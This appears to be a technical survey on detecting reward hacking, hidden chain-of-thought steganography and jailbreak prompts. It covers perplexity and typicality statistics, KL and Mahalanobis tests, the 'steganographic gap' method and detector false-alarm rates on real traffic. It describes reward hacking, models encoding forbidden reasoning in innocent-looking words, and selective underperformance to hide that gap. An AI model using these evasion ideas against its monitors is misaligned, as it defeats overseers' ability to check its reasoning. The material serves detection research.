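Suppose a model always chooses among four tokens with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, which gives an entropy of 1.75 bits per token. The table shows the results when an inspector uses these original probabilities to evaluate text produced in other ways. The third column gives the text length at which the expected deviation reaches three standard deviations.

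| How the model chooses tokens | Average surprise (bits) | Tokens needed | KL divergence per token (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 1.75 | – | 0 |
| Temperature 0.7 | 1.56 | 173 | 0.04 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 1.36 | 42 | 0.18 |
| Always the likeliest token | 1.00 | 11 | 1.00 |
| After reward training: first token 25%, second token 75% | 1.75 | never | 0.94 |

At a temperature of 0.7, a 1,000-token answer is about seven standard deviations too probable, even without a hidden aim. An inspector who knows the temperature can remove this deviation by computing l and h from the adjusted probabilities. *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers* similarly rescales the probabilities for models that choose only from the 100 most likely tokens. An inspector who doesn't know the settings can't use this statistic to distinguish a low temperature from training that favours probable text.

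The last row shows the opposite problem. A reward-trained model's answers are typical under its own probabilities, so the inspector needs the model as it was before reward training. Evaluated with that older model, the expected difference between l and h per token is

KL(new‖old) − [H(old) − H(new)],

where both models continue the same texts. Reward training tends to make a model's choices less varied, so the entropy it loses can offset the divergence. In the last row they cancel exactly. Each token carries nearly one bit of evidence that the model has changed, yet the average surprise is normal at any length. Counting tokens would reveal the change quickly, because the last two tokens have disappeared. Fifty ordinary tokens would include neither of them less than once in a million times.

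This statistic may fail to detect repetition, a common result of reward hacking, for a different reason. After a phrase has appeared a few times, a language model usually gives the next repetition a high probability, so the surprise and the entropy fall together.

### Divergence from the original model

An inspector who has both models can estimate the KL divergence directly from the trained model's answers, and changes in entropy can't hide it. Many developers subtract a multiple of this divergence from the reward during training to discourage unusual answers that the reward model may score incorrectly.

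In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied how quality changes as a language model is optimized further. Because human judgement is expensive, they used a fixed "gold" reward model instead. They trained a proxy reward model on data labelled by the gold model, then optimized the language model against the proxy.

*InfoRM* (Miao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) used the same design with a language model of 1.4 billion parameters and a gold model of 7 billion. Late in training, as the divergence grew, the proxy score kept rising while the gold score fell. Mislabelling a quarter of the preference data made this much worse. With a differently trained proxy, both scores kept rising as the divergence grew. A large divergence can therefore accompany either improvement or hacking, depending on the reward model. It can also arise without any reward, as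 in the four-token example, where a temperature of 0.7 produces 39 bits of divergence over 1,000 tokens.

The divergence is harder to measure for image models because it has no simple formula for diffusion models (Jena, Taghibakhshi and colleagues, 2024). Their paper, *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, instead uses an upper bound that adds up the differences between the two models' noise predictions over all denoising steps. It also describes a "reference mismatch". If people prefer a style that the original model rarely produced, learning that style counts as divergence even though the developer wanted it.

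A penalty on the divergence may not prevent hacking either. Liang, Zhang and Yang (2026), in *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*, trained image models on several rewards. One was GenEval, which checks whether a picture meets the prompt's requirements for composition. The models learned to draw the right objects but often simplified the background or left it out. The penalty slowed the reward's growth, but models trained with and without it hacked in similar ways once they reached comparable rewards. This is a qualitative observation about the pictures, so it is worth repeating with measurements.

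If this holds up, the penalty mainly delays hacking. The penalty would also make divergence a less useful warning sign, because a penalized model might reach the same reward and hack just as much while diverging less, which would make it look safer. Adding a reward for human preference made the pictures richer and delayed the shortcuts, but the shortcuts could still become dominant with enough training.

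The penalty also holds back legitimate improvement, as He, Ye and colleagues (2025) explain in *GARDO*. With a penalty of strength β, the ideal trained model produces an image x with probability

p*(x) = (1/Z) · p_old(x) · exp(R(x)/β),

where R is the reward and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Two images with equal rewards therefore keep the same relative frequency as in the original model. If one was a thousand times rarer, its reward must be 6.9β higher for the two to become equally common, even if people like them equally. And as the model improves, its divergence from the fixed original grows, until the penalty can dominate the training.

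In GARDO, He and colleagues apply the penalty only to the images whose reward looks least trustworthy, and they found that about 10% of each batch was enough. They score each image by taking the share of the batch it beats on the training reward and subtracting the average share it beats on two other reward models. An image that beats 95% on the training reward but only 40% on the others would score 0.55, which suggests that its reward is spurious. This check needs no distribution of innocent images, but it will miss a flaw that all three reward models share.

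GARDO also periodically replaces the original model in the penalty with a recent copy of the model being trained. The divergence then measures only the change since the last replacement, so an inspector has to keep the original model to measure the total change.

Jena and colleagues prove that without any penalty, and with no limit on what the model can represent, maximizing the average reward makes the model produce a single highest-scoring image for each prompt. That image might be ordinary, so a test on one copy could find nothing wrong, but comparing ten images from the same prompt would show that they are identical.

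### Outliers in a reward model

The differently trained proxy in the 2024 experiments also provides a way to look for hacked answers. Miao and colleagues wanted a representation that contains what matters for human preference and little else. Their reward model compresses each answer into a short vector and computes the score from it. In training, it maximizes

I(S; Y) − β · I(X; S | Y),

where X is the pair of answers, S is their compressed representation, Y is which answer people preferred, and I is mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. The first term favours information that predicts preference, and the second removes the rest. In practice, the program optimizes an approximation to this objective.

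The first test grouped the reward-trained model's answers into clusters in this space. For each cluster, it multiplied the number of answers by the distance from the cluster's centre to the nearest answer from before reward training, then added up the results to give an index. With a 7-billion-parameter chatbot optimized against an ordinary reward model, the index jumped between training steps 600 and 700 and stayed high. However, the index grows with the number of answers, so it has no natural threshold.

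Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, replaced the index with a Mahalanobis test:

1. Collect answers from the model before reward training and compute the mean and covariance of their compressed vectors.
2. Compute the squared Mahalanobis distance of each answer from the reward-trained model.
3. Use the chi-squared distribution to find how often an ordinary answer would be at least that far away. This assumes that the ordinary vectors are Gaussian.
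4. Flag the answer if that probability is below 1%, and report the share of answers flagged.

For a vector with 128 coordinates, the squared distance averages 128 for ordinary answers, and the test flags any answer above about 168. If reward training changed nothing, the test should flag about 1% of answers.

The experiments covered four language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, prompts from 15 datasets, and rewards for being helpful and harmless. GPT-4 labelled an answer as hacked if it was severely repetitive, refused a harmless request out of excessive caution, or strayed far from the question. Answers labelled as hacked had much larger distances than the others. The share of outliers was low early in training and rose sharply later. Stopping training when the share rose gave better answers than using a KL penalty.

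Detection depended on the choice of both representation and distance measure. Outliers in an ordinary reward model's representation didn't reliably correspond to hacked answers, and neither Euclidean nor cosine distance separated the hacked answers clearly.

One explanation is that the Mahalanobis distance reflects the reward model's uncertainty. If the preference data hardly varies in some direction, the reward model has little basis for scoring answers that differ in that direction. Miao and colleagues show that, for a reward that is linear in the vector, subtracting a multiple of the distance amounts to assuming the worst reward consistent with the data. Their proof assumes that the preference data comes from the model before reward training. The main experiments used preference data from a public dataset instead, so the argument applies to them only loosely.

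The plots of distances show a clear separation, but they don't give a detection rate at a measured false-alarm rate. The true false-alarm rate may exceed the nominal 1%, because Miao and colleagues keep only vectors within a central region to make the data more Gaussian. If this removed the most distant tenth of the reference answers, the estimated covariance would shrink, and the false-alarm rate on new ordinary answers would rise to nearly 2% even with perfectly Gaussian data. Heavier tails would raise it further. GPT-4's three criteria describe rather conspicuous failures, and an answer that flattered the user or stated a falsehood persuasively could earn a high reward without meeting any of them.

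Miao and colleagues then added the distance to the training objective as a penalty, as Tang and colleagues had done with their noise test. The share of outliers stayed low, but this by itself is not evidence of less hacking, because the training optimized that statistic. GPT-4's comparisons are better evidence. On prompts about harmful requests, it preferred the penalized Llama 2 model's answers 39% of the time and the unpenalized model's 16% of the time, with ties in the rest. On requests for help, the gap was only four percentage points, 28% to 24%. Since the 2024 and 2025 papers come from the same group and use GPT-4 in similar ways, they don't independently confirm each other.

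### When there is no innocent reference

The tests on reward-trained models compare each model's answers with the output of an earlier version. This comparison is much harder to justify for a chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before answering. Developers monitor this text for signs of misconduct, but if training penalizes forbidden reasoning, a model might learn to encode it in innocent-looking words. This would be a form of steganography, as is hiding messages in image latents.

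Classical detection compares a suspicious text with a distribution of innocent ones. In *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026) argue that this is circular for a model's reasoning, because collecting innocent examples requires already knowing which texts contain hidden content. Another model can't supply the reference either, because normal reasoning differs greatly between models and training methods. Strange wording is weak evidence of hidden content because it can be a harmless by-product of training, and a well-hidden message can look completely normal.

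Anwar and colleagues, one of whom works at the UK AI Security Institute, propose to examine what a text enables its readers to do. They compare a receiver, who may be able to decode hidden content, with a sentinel, a trusted model of similar ability that doesn't know the code. Both attempt the same task with and without the text. The usable information I is the improvement in the best score each can achieve when it has the text. The steganographic gap is

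Δ = I_receiver − I_sentinel,

and dividing by I_receiver gives a normalized gap with a maximum of 1. When the model reasons for its own use, it is both the sender and the receiver.

One experiment used models trained to track a series of coin flips with code words, such as "Sun" for heads and "Moon" for tails. With the most elaborate code, the reasoning raised the receiver's accuracy by 52 percentage points. The normalized gap was 0.92 for a sentinel trained without code words, which means its accuracy rose by only about 4 points. The gap fell to 0.29 for a sentinel that knew half the code words. Giving a sentinel more time to think also narrowed the gap, because it sometimes worked out the code.

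A second experiment used a real cipher. GPT-4.1 was trained on 2,000 to 6,000 examples of encoded reasoning about programs with a hidden backdoor, and the task was to recover the input that activates the backdoor. The gap grew with the amount of training. It was smaller for sentinels based on GPT-4.1 than for those based on the newer GPT-5, perhaps because models from the same family can partly read each other's encoded reasoning.

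This method can in principle detect a message whose distribution is identical to that of innocent text, which no typicality test can do. But the inspector must choose a task to which the hidden content is relevant. When Anwar and colleagues encoded the words but left the numbers readable, the gap was near zero for solving maths problems and large for detecting remarks about being in a test. The inspector must also be able to replay the text, and its effects must appear during the test, so a message that a model acts on weeks later would go unnoticed. A model could also hide the gap by deliberately doing badly, but it would have to do so selectively, because ignoring its own reasoning altogether would look suspicious.

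The tester must choose a sentinel instead of a reference distribution. A sentinel that is less capable than the receiver can produce a gap even without a code, so Anwar and colleagues recommend comparing several. They also criticize an Anthropic method that trains one copy of a base model on the original reasoning and another on paraphrases, then compares their performance. Paraphrasing may preserve a code or remove legitimate steps, so the result is hard to interpret whether or not performance differs.

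A gap of zero also doesn't mean that nobody optimized the text. Anwar and colleagues trained a model to summarize loan applications and then predict the decision from its own summary. In the data, lenders rejected every English applicant and accepted every Welsh one. The training penalized any mention of nationality but rewarded a negative tone for English applicants and a positive tone for Welsh ones. The model predicted about 90% of decisions correctly, compared with 70% for the legitimate rule based on income and expenses. In the test, the trained model and an untrained sentinel both reached 88% when they predicted decisions from the summaries. There was no positive gap because any reader who looked for the bias could detect it in the tone.

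## Prompts and false alarms on real traffic

A chatbot operator has to judge each prompt as it arrives, usually without knowing how the user came up with it. Some prompts are jailbreaks, which get the model to help with something its developer trained it to refuse. People write some jailbreaks by hand and find others with search programs. To catch the ones found by search with a typicality test, the operator has to compare each prompt with what ordinary users type. Researchers have often used tidy collections of instructions for this comparison, but real prompts are much messier.

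### Improbable text

Early search programs mostly produced suffixes, strings of apparent gibberish at the end of a request. A perplexity filter runs a language model over the prompt and flags the prompt if its average surprise per token is too high. Perplexity is 2 raised to the power of that average, measured in bits, so a perplexity of 1,000 means about 10 bits per token.

Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, used GPT-2 to measure the perplexity of about 1,400 machine-optimized attack prompts. Nearly 90% had a perplexity above 1,000. But among roughly 175,000 ordinary prompts, some had a perplexity ten times higher than the attacks. These were often very short, or contained code, mathematics, misspellings or languages other than English.

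Average surprise varies more among short prompts, so the threshold should depend on length. Alon and Kamfonas trained a small classifier on perplexity and length. It caught 355 of the 359 suffix attacks in their test set but missed all 23 human-written jailbreaks.

Both results have a theoretical explanation. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025) notes that perplexity is the optimal statistic for distinguishing a reference model's text from tokens picked uniformly at random. Random picking makes all sequences of the same length equally likely, so the ratio of the two probabilities depends only on how probable the text is under the reference model. Gibberish suffixes are close enough to random tokens for this to work. In the same paper, perplexity almost perfectly separated 128 machine-optimized strings from real queries in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations.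 Fluent attacks don't resemble random tokens, so the argument doesn't apply to them.

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that a perplexity filter Google tested for its Gemini models also worked extremely well on unreadable attacks and poorly on readable ones.

Fluent attacks can even be more probable than ordinary text. *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026) describes harmful documents planted in collections that a chatbot searches for answers. A perplexity test had AUROCs of 0.548, 0.760 and 0.197 on three such collections. In the third, which contained financial texts, the planted documents had an average perplexity of 11.4, compared with 20.1 for the genuine ones. A two-sided test would hardly help, because the genuine documents' perplexity had a standard deviation of 13.9, which puts the planted ones well within the normal range.

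A long prompt can also hide a short suffix. Suppose 180 ordinary tokens average 4 bits of surprise and a 20-token suffix averages 12. The whole prompt averages only 4.8 bits, but a 10-token window inside the suffix still averages 12. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023) therefore tested a windowed filter alongside the plain one. Both caught virtually every suffix attack. When the optimizer also tried to keep perplexity low, its prompts could nearly always pass the plain filter, but only about 20% passed the windowed one, and the attacks became much less effective. The paper left open whether better optimizers would overcome this.

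The threshold was the highest perplexity in a collection of harmful requests without suffixes, so the filter raised no false alarms on that collection. On ordinary instructions from another collection, the plain filter flagged 6.3% and the windowed filter 8.9%, averaged over five models. The false-alarm rate rose only because the prompts came from a different source.

### Thresholds from tidy prompts

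Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) at the University at Albany studied this effect systematically in *Beyond AUROC*. They tested four detectors that use a model's internal values, plus windowed perplexity, on four open language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

The detector closest to a typicality test is MTK. It has 1,600 reference prompts, half of them benign and half malicious. At each layer, it sorts them by how close their activations are to those of the new prompt and computes

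r = (k + 1)/2 + (1/k) Σ mⱼ,

where mⱼ is the number of malicious references that rank ahead of the jth nearest benign one, and the sum runs over the k nearest benign references. The result is the average rank of those k references. MTK then uses an isolation forest, a method that measures how easily random splits separate a point from the rest, to flag prompts whose ranks across the layers are unusual.

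GradSafe compares the gradients a prompt produces with those of safe and unsafe examples. HiddenDetect looks for signs of refusal in the activations. The linear probe is a simple classifier trained on MTK's reference prompts.

Tehabsim and colleagues set each detector's threshold to flag 5% of 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions. They then applied the same thresholds to 500 harmless prompts from ToxicChat, which contains prompts from real users. The table shows the share of the ToxicChat prompts that each detector flagged.

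| Detector | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 23.6% | 11.6% | 27.2% | 25.2% |
| Linear probe | 19.8% | 12.4% | 16.6% | 16.4% |
| GradSafe | 7.8% | 11.0% | 30.4% | 26.0% |
| HiddenDetect | 7.8% | 6.8% | 2.6% | 9.8% |
| Windowed perplexity | 16.2% | 12.2% | 13.8% | 17.4% |

A threshold based on only 200 prompts is imprecise, but chance alone would rarely push the false-alarm rate above about 9%. On harmless WildChat prompts, the rate exceeded 5% in 19 of the 20 combinations. Setting MTK's threshold with ToxicChat prompts gave fewer false alarms than setting it with the same number of Dolly prompts, so sample size wasn't the cause of the high rates.

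MTK and the linear probe had this problem partly because Dolly prompts were also among their benign references. New Dolly prompts therefore looked especially normal, which made the threshold too low for other prompts. This can't be the whole explanation, because perplexity uses no such references and had the same problem.

### Detection after recalibration

Tehabsim and colleagues brought false-alarm rates back to roughly 5% by setting the threshold on real prompts from ToxicChat. But MTK's average detection rate across twelve families of jailbreaks then fell from 96.5% to 57.0% on Llama-2 and from 93.3% to 74.2% on Llama-3, because much of the earlier success had come from flagging far more prompts than intended.

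The next table gives average detection rates in percent after recalibration, first with a 5% false-alarm budget and then with a 1% budget.

| Detector | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 57.0 / 12.5 | 74.2 / 17.4 | 60.8 / 16.0 | 55.4 / 36.9 |
| Linear probe | 70.5 / 36.3 | 68.3 / 41.6 | 50.6 / 28.6 | 40.3 / 18.8 |
| GradSafe | 69.7 / 22.0 | 64.6 / 20.0 | 35.0 / 17.8 | 41.0 / 21.3 |
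| HiddenDetect | 48.8 / 7.9 | 8.5 / 1.2 | 9.4 / 0.8 | 52.9 / 26.8 |
| Windowed perplexity | 25.2 / 17.1 | 23.3 / 16.0 | 21.3 / 12.3 | 12.1 / 8.5 |

With a false-alarm budget of 1%, every detector caught less than half of the attacks on average. Because 1% of the 500 test prompts is only five, the actual false-alarm rates ranged from 0.4% to 2.0%. The table doesn't rank the detectors fairly, because Tehabsim and colleagues had to adapt HiddenDetect, and GradSafe for three of the models.

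On Llama-2, MTK had an average AUROC of 0.935, compared with 0.574 for windowed perplexity. Perplexity is useless against fluent attacks, which lowers its average. But at a 1% budget, it caught more attacks than MTK. It caught every prompt in SAA, a family of suffix attacks, while MTK caught none.

The results for single families show how misleading AUROC can be. With a 5% budget, MTK had these results:

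| Attack family | Model | AUROC | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAA (suffixes) | Llama-3 | 0.918 | 0.2% |
| SAA (suffixes) | Llama-2 | 0.942 | 11.4% |
| Zulu (translation) | Llama-2 | 0.902 | 3.4% |
| AutoDAN (evolved templates) | Mistral | 0.925 | 10.8% |
| DrAttack (split requests) | Mistral | 0.928 | 12.4% |

The scores of SAA prompts were bunched together, so on Llama-2 the detection rate for SAA rose from 11% to 100% when the false-alarm rate rose from 5.4% to 7.6%. AUROC does not reveal this sensitivity. If the scores followed two bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.918 would mean a detection rate of about 63% at a 5% false-alarm rate. But if every attack scores higher than 92% of ordinary prompts and lower than the other 8%, the AUROC is 0.92 and a test with a 5% false-alarm rate detects none of the attacks.

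This wasn't unique to MTK. In 11 of the 16 pairs of internal detector and model, at least one family with 50 or more prompts had an AUROC of at least 0.85 and a detection rate below 20%. Without SAA, the count fell to 9, and 8 of those involved the Zulu translations.

All the attacks were already published and none targeted these detectors, so the results are little evidence of how the detectors would perform against an attacker who knows about them. The detection rates also cover all attack prompts, including those that would not have led to a harmful answer.

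### Changing the reference set

MTK's results depend on which 1,600 prompts serve as references. When Tehabsim and colleagues drew new reference sets but kept the test prompts and the isolation forest's random settings fixed, the detection rate for SAA on Mistral ranged from 0% to 100%. They also ran the whole published procedure 50 times with different random seeds, and the seed supplied with the software ranked first or second by AUROC for every model. They don't speculate about why, but a single published run may be unusually favourable.

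They also replaced 200 of the 800 malicious references with either prompts resembling SAA or, as a control, ordinary harmful requests. The table gives the detection rate in percent for SAA, followed by the average for the other eleven families. Each figure is an average over three reference sets, with the threshold reset to a 5% budget.

| Replacement | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
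| None | 4.0 / 61.0 | 0.2 / 78.5 | 43.8 / 47.2 | 1.1 / 56.3 |
| Ordinary harmful requests | 0.0 / 55.5 | 0.2 / 78.9 | 35.7 / 41.7 | 0.9 / 55.9 |
| Prompts resembling SAA | 70.6 / 56.4 | 100 / 72.7 | 32.4 / 9.5 | 100 / 49.2 |

On Llama-3 and Vicuna, adding examples of SAA to the reference set let MTK detect all SAA prompts, but detection of the other attack families fell by six or seven percentage points. On Mistral, the same change slightly reduced detection of SAA and nearly eliminated detection of the other families. An operator who adds each newly discovered attack to the reference set therefore has to retest all the old ones.

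Three entries in the pool of malicious prompts had broken formatting. On Llama-2, reference sets that happened to include more of them tended to give SAA a higher AUROC, with a rank correlation of 0.83. Replacing them with ordinary malicious prompts lowered the AUROC.

### Rare attacks in a large stream

Suppose an operator receives a million prompts, 100 of which come from an optimizer. A test with a 90% detection rate and a 1% false-alarm rate would flag 90 of those and about 10,000 harmless prompts, so fewer than one flag in a hundred would be correct. If the test instead had MTK's false-alarm rate on Llama-2, 23.6%, it would flag about 236,000 harmless prompts, and only one flag in 2,600 would be correct. At two minutes per flag, a person would need over 330 hours to check the flags in the first case and almost 7,900 in the second.

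For half of the flags to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to be 0.009%, or one in 11,000. Even with no false alarms, the operator would need to test about 33,000 harmless prompts to be 95% confident that the true rate is below 0.009%.

A 90% detection rate is also optimistic at a 1% false alarm rate. MTK detects an average of 12.5% of attacks on Llama-2, so the operator would find about 12 of the 100 attacks among the same 10,000 false alarms.

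### Recalibrating on live traffic

Thresholds set on real prompts seem to transfer better. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, screens conversations for help with weapons of mass destruction. The classifiers are trained on examples of harmful and harmless content, so they aren't typicality tests, but they need thresholds too. Two of the systems, set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat prompts, refused 0.073% and 0.038% of Anthropic's traffic. These rates include any correct refusals, so the false-alarm rates can hardly have been higher.

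In other settings, a detector may catch almost nothing after recalibration. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested detectors for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads. On two collections of documents, one trained detector scored harmless texts so high that keeping false alarms at 1% meant raising the threshold to the maximum. It then missed 98.3% and 99.3% of the attacks. On a third collection, it missed 14% with a recalibrated threshold and 95% with one taken from another source. A transferred threshold can therefore be too high as well as too low, and an operator who watches only the number of alarms may not notice.

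Traffic also differs within a single company's products. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to read the activations of an AI agent from their company, Reflection AI. They set its threshold to flag 5% of harmless but challenging sessions. It flagged 0.56% of 3,217 real coding sessions, but 6.9% of harmless sessions in a test set drawn from deployment data and 19% of harmless sessions from one outside vendor (standard error nearly 9 points). *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) also calls distribution shift a difficult problem, both for classifiers that read activations and for language models used as classifiers.

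### One verdict per account

Another remedy is to judge all the prompts from one account together, as batch tests do with images. As with images, this works only if the attacks are concentrated. A hundred attacks from one account would stand out, but they would barely change any account's average if they were spread evenly across 100 busy accounts.

One person's prompts also resemble each other more than prompts drawn at random from everyone's traffic, so a test shouldn't treat them as independent draws. A programmer sends mostly code, and someone who writes in Zulu does so every day. If the scores of two prompts from the same user have a correlation of just 0.1, the average over 100 prompts has more than three times the standard deviation it would have with independent prompts. A threshold set to give 1% false alarms under independence would then flag about 24% of innocent accounts.

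The operator should therefore set the threshold on whole accounts or sessions. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026) does this for streams of prompts. It limits the share of streams from a single known source that raise an alarm, and sets a separate limit for streams that switch between two known sources. The second limit matters because a harmless change of subject can look like the start of an attack.

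Per-prompt tests have the opposite problem in long sessions, because a single false alarm can interrupt the work. If a test wrongly flags 0.05% of harmless exchanges and its errors are independent, it will interrupt about 5% of harmless 100-exchange sessions. Alfano and colleagues chose their threshold at the session level for this reason.

### Using a flag to trigger a closer look

Jain and colleagues suggested in 2023 that a flagged prompt could go to another defence, so that a false alarm would use some extra computation but the user would still get an answer. Anthropic's system works this way. In the version that Cunningham and colleagues tested on live traffic in December 2025, a classifier that needs little computation reads the model's activations and escalates about 5.5% of traffic to one that needs more. Together, the two refused 0.05% of traffic. Anthropic puts the extra computation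 at about 1%.

As with two-stage tests for backdoors, the first stage has to catch nearly every attack. For an earlier version, Cunningham and colleagues set the first threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of known attacks, which sent about 10% of traffic to the second stage. MTK on Llama-2 would escalate about 5% of traffic, much like Anthropic's lightweight classifier, but it would escalate only 57% of the attacks in the Albany tests. A perplexity filter would escalate even fewer attacks. Either could be useful as one of several triggers, since perplexity catches suffix attacks that MTK misses.

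An operator can also make false alarms less disruptive for the user. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says Anthropic deliberately blocks many cybersecurity requests that are probably harmless, and that a new classifier flags more ordinary coding requests than before. The user gets a notice, and a less capable model answers instead. The announcement doesn't give a false-alarm rate. For a different safeguard on the same model, which restricts help with developing advanced AI, Fortune (2026) reported Anthropic's estimate that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic, or 300 prompts in a million. Anthropic first applied those restrictions without telling users, then apologized and made them visible.
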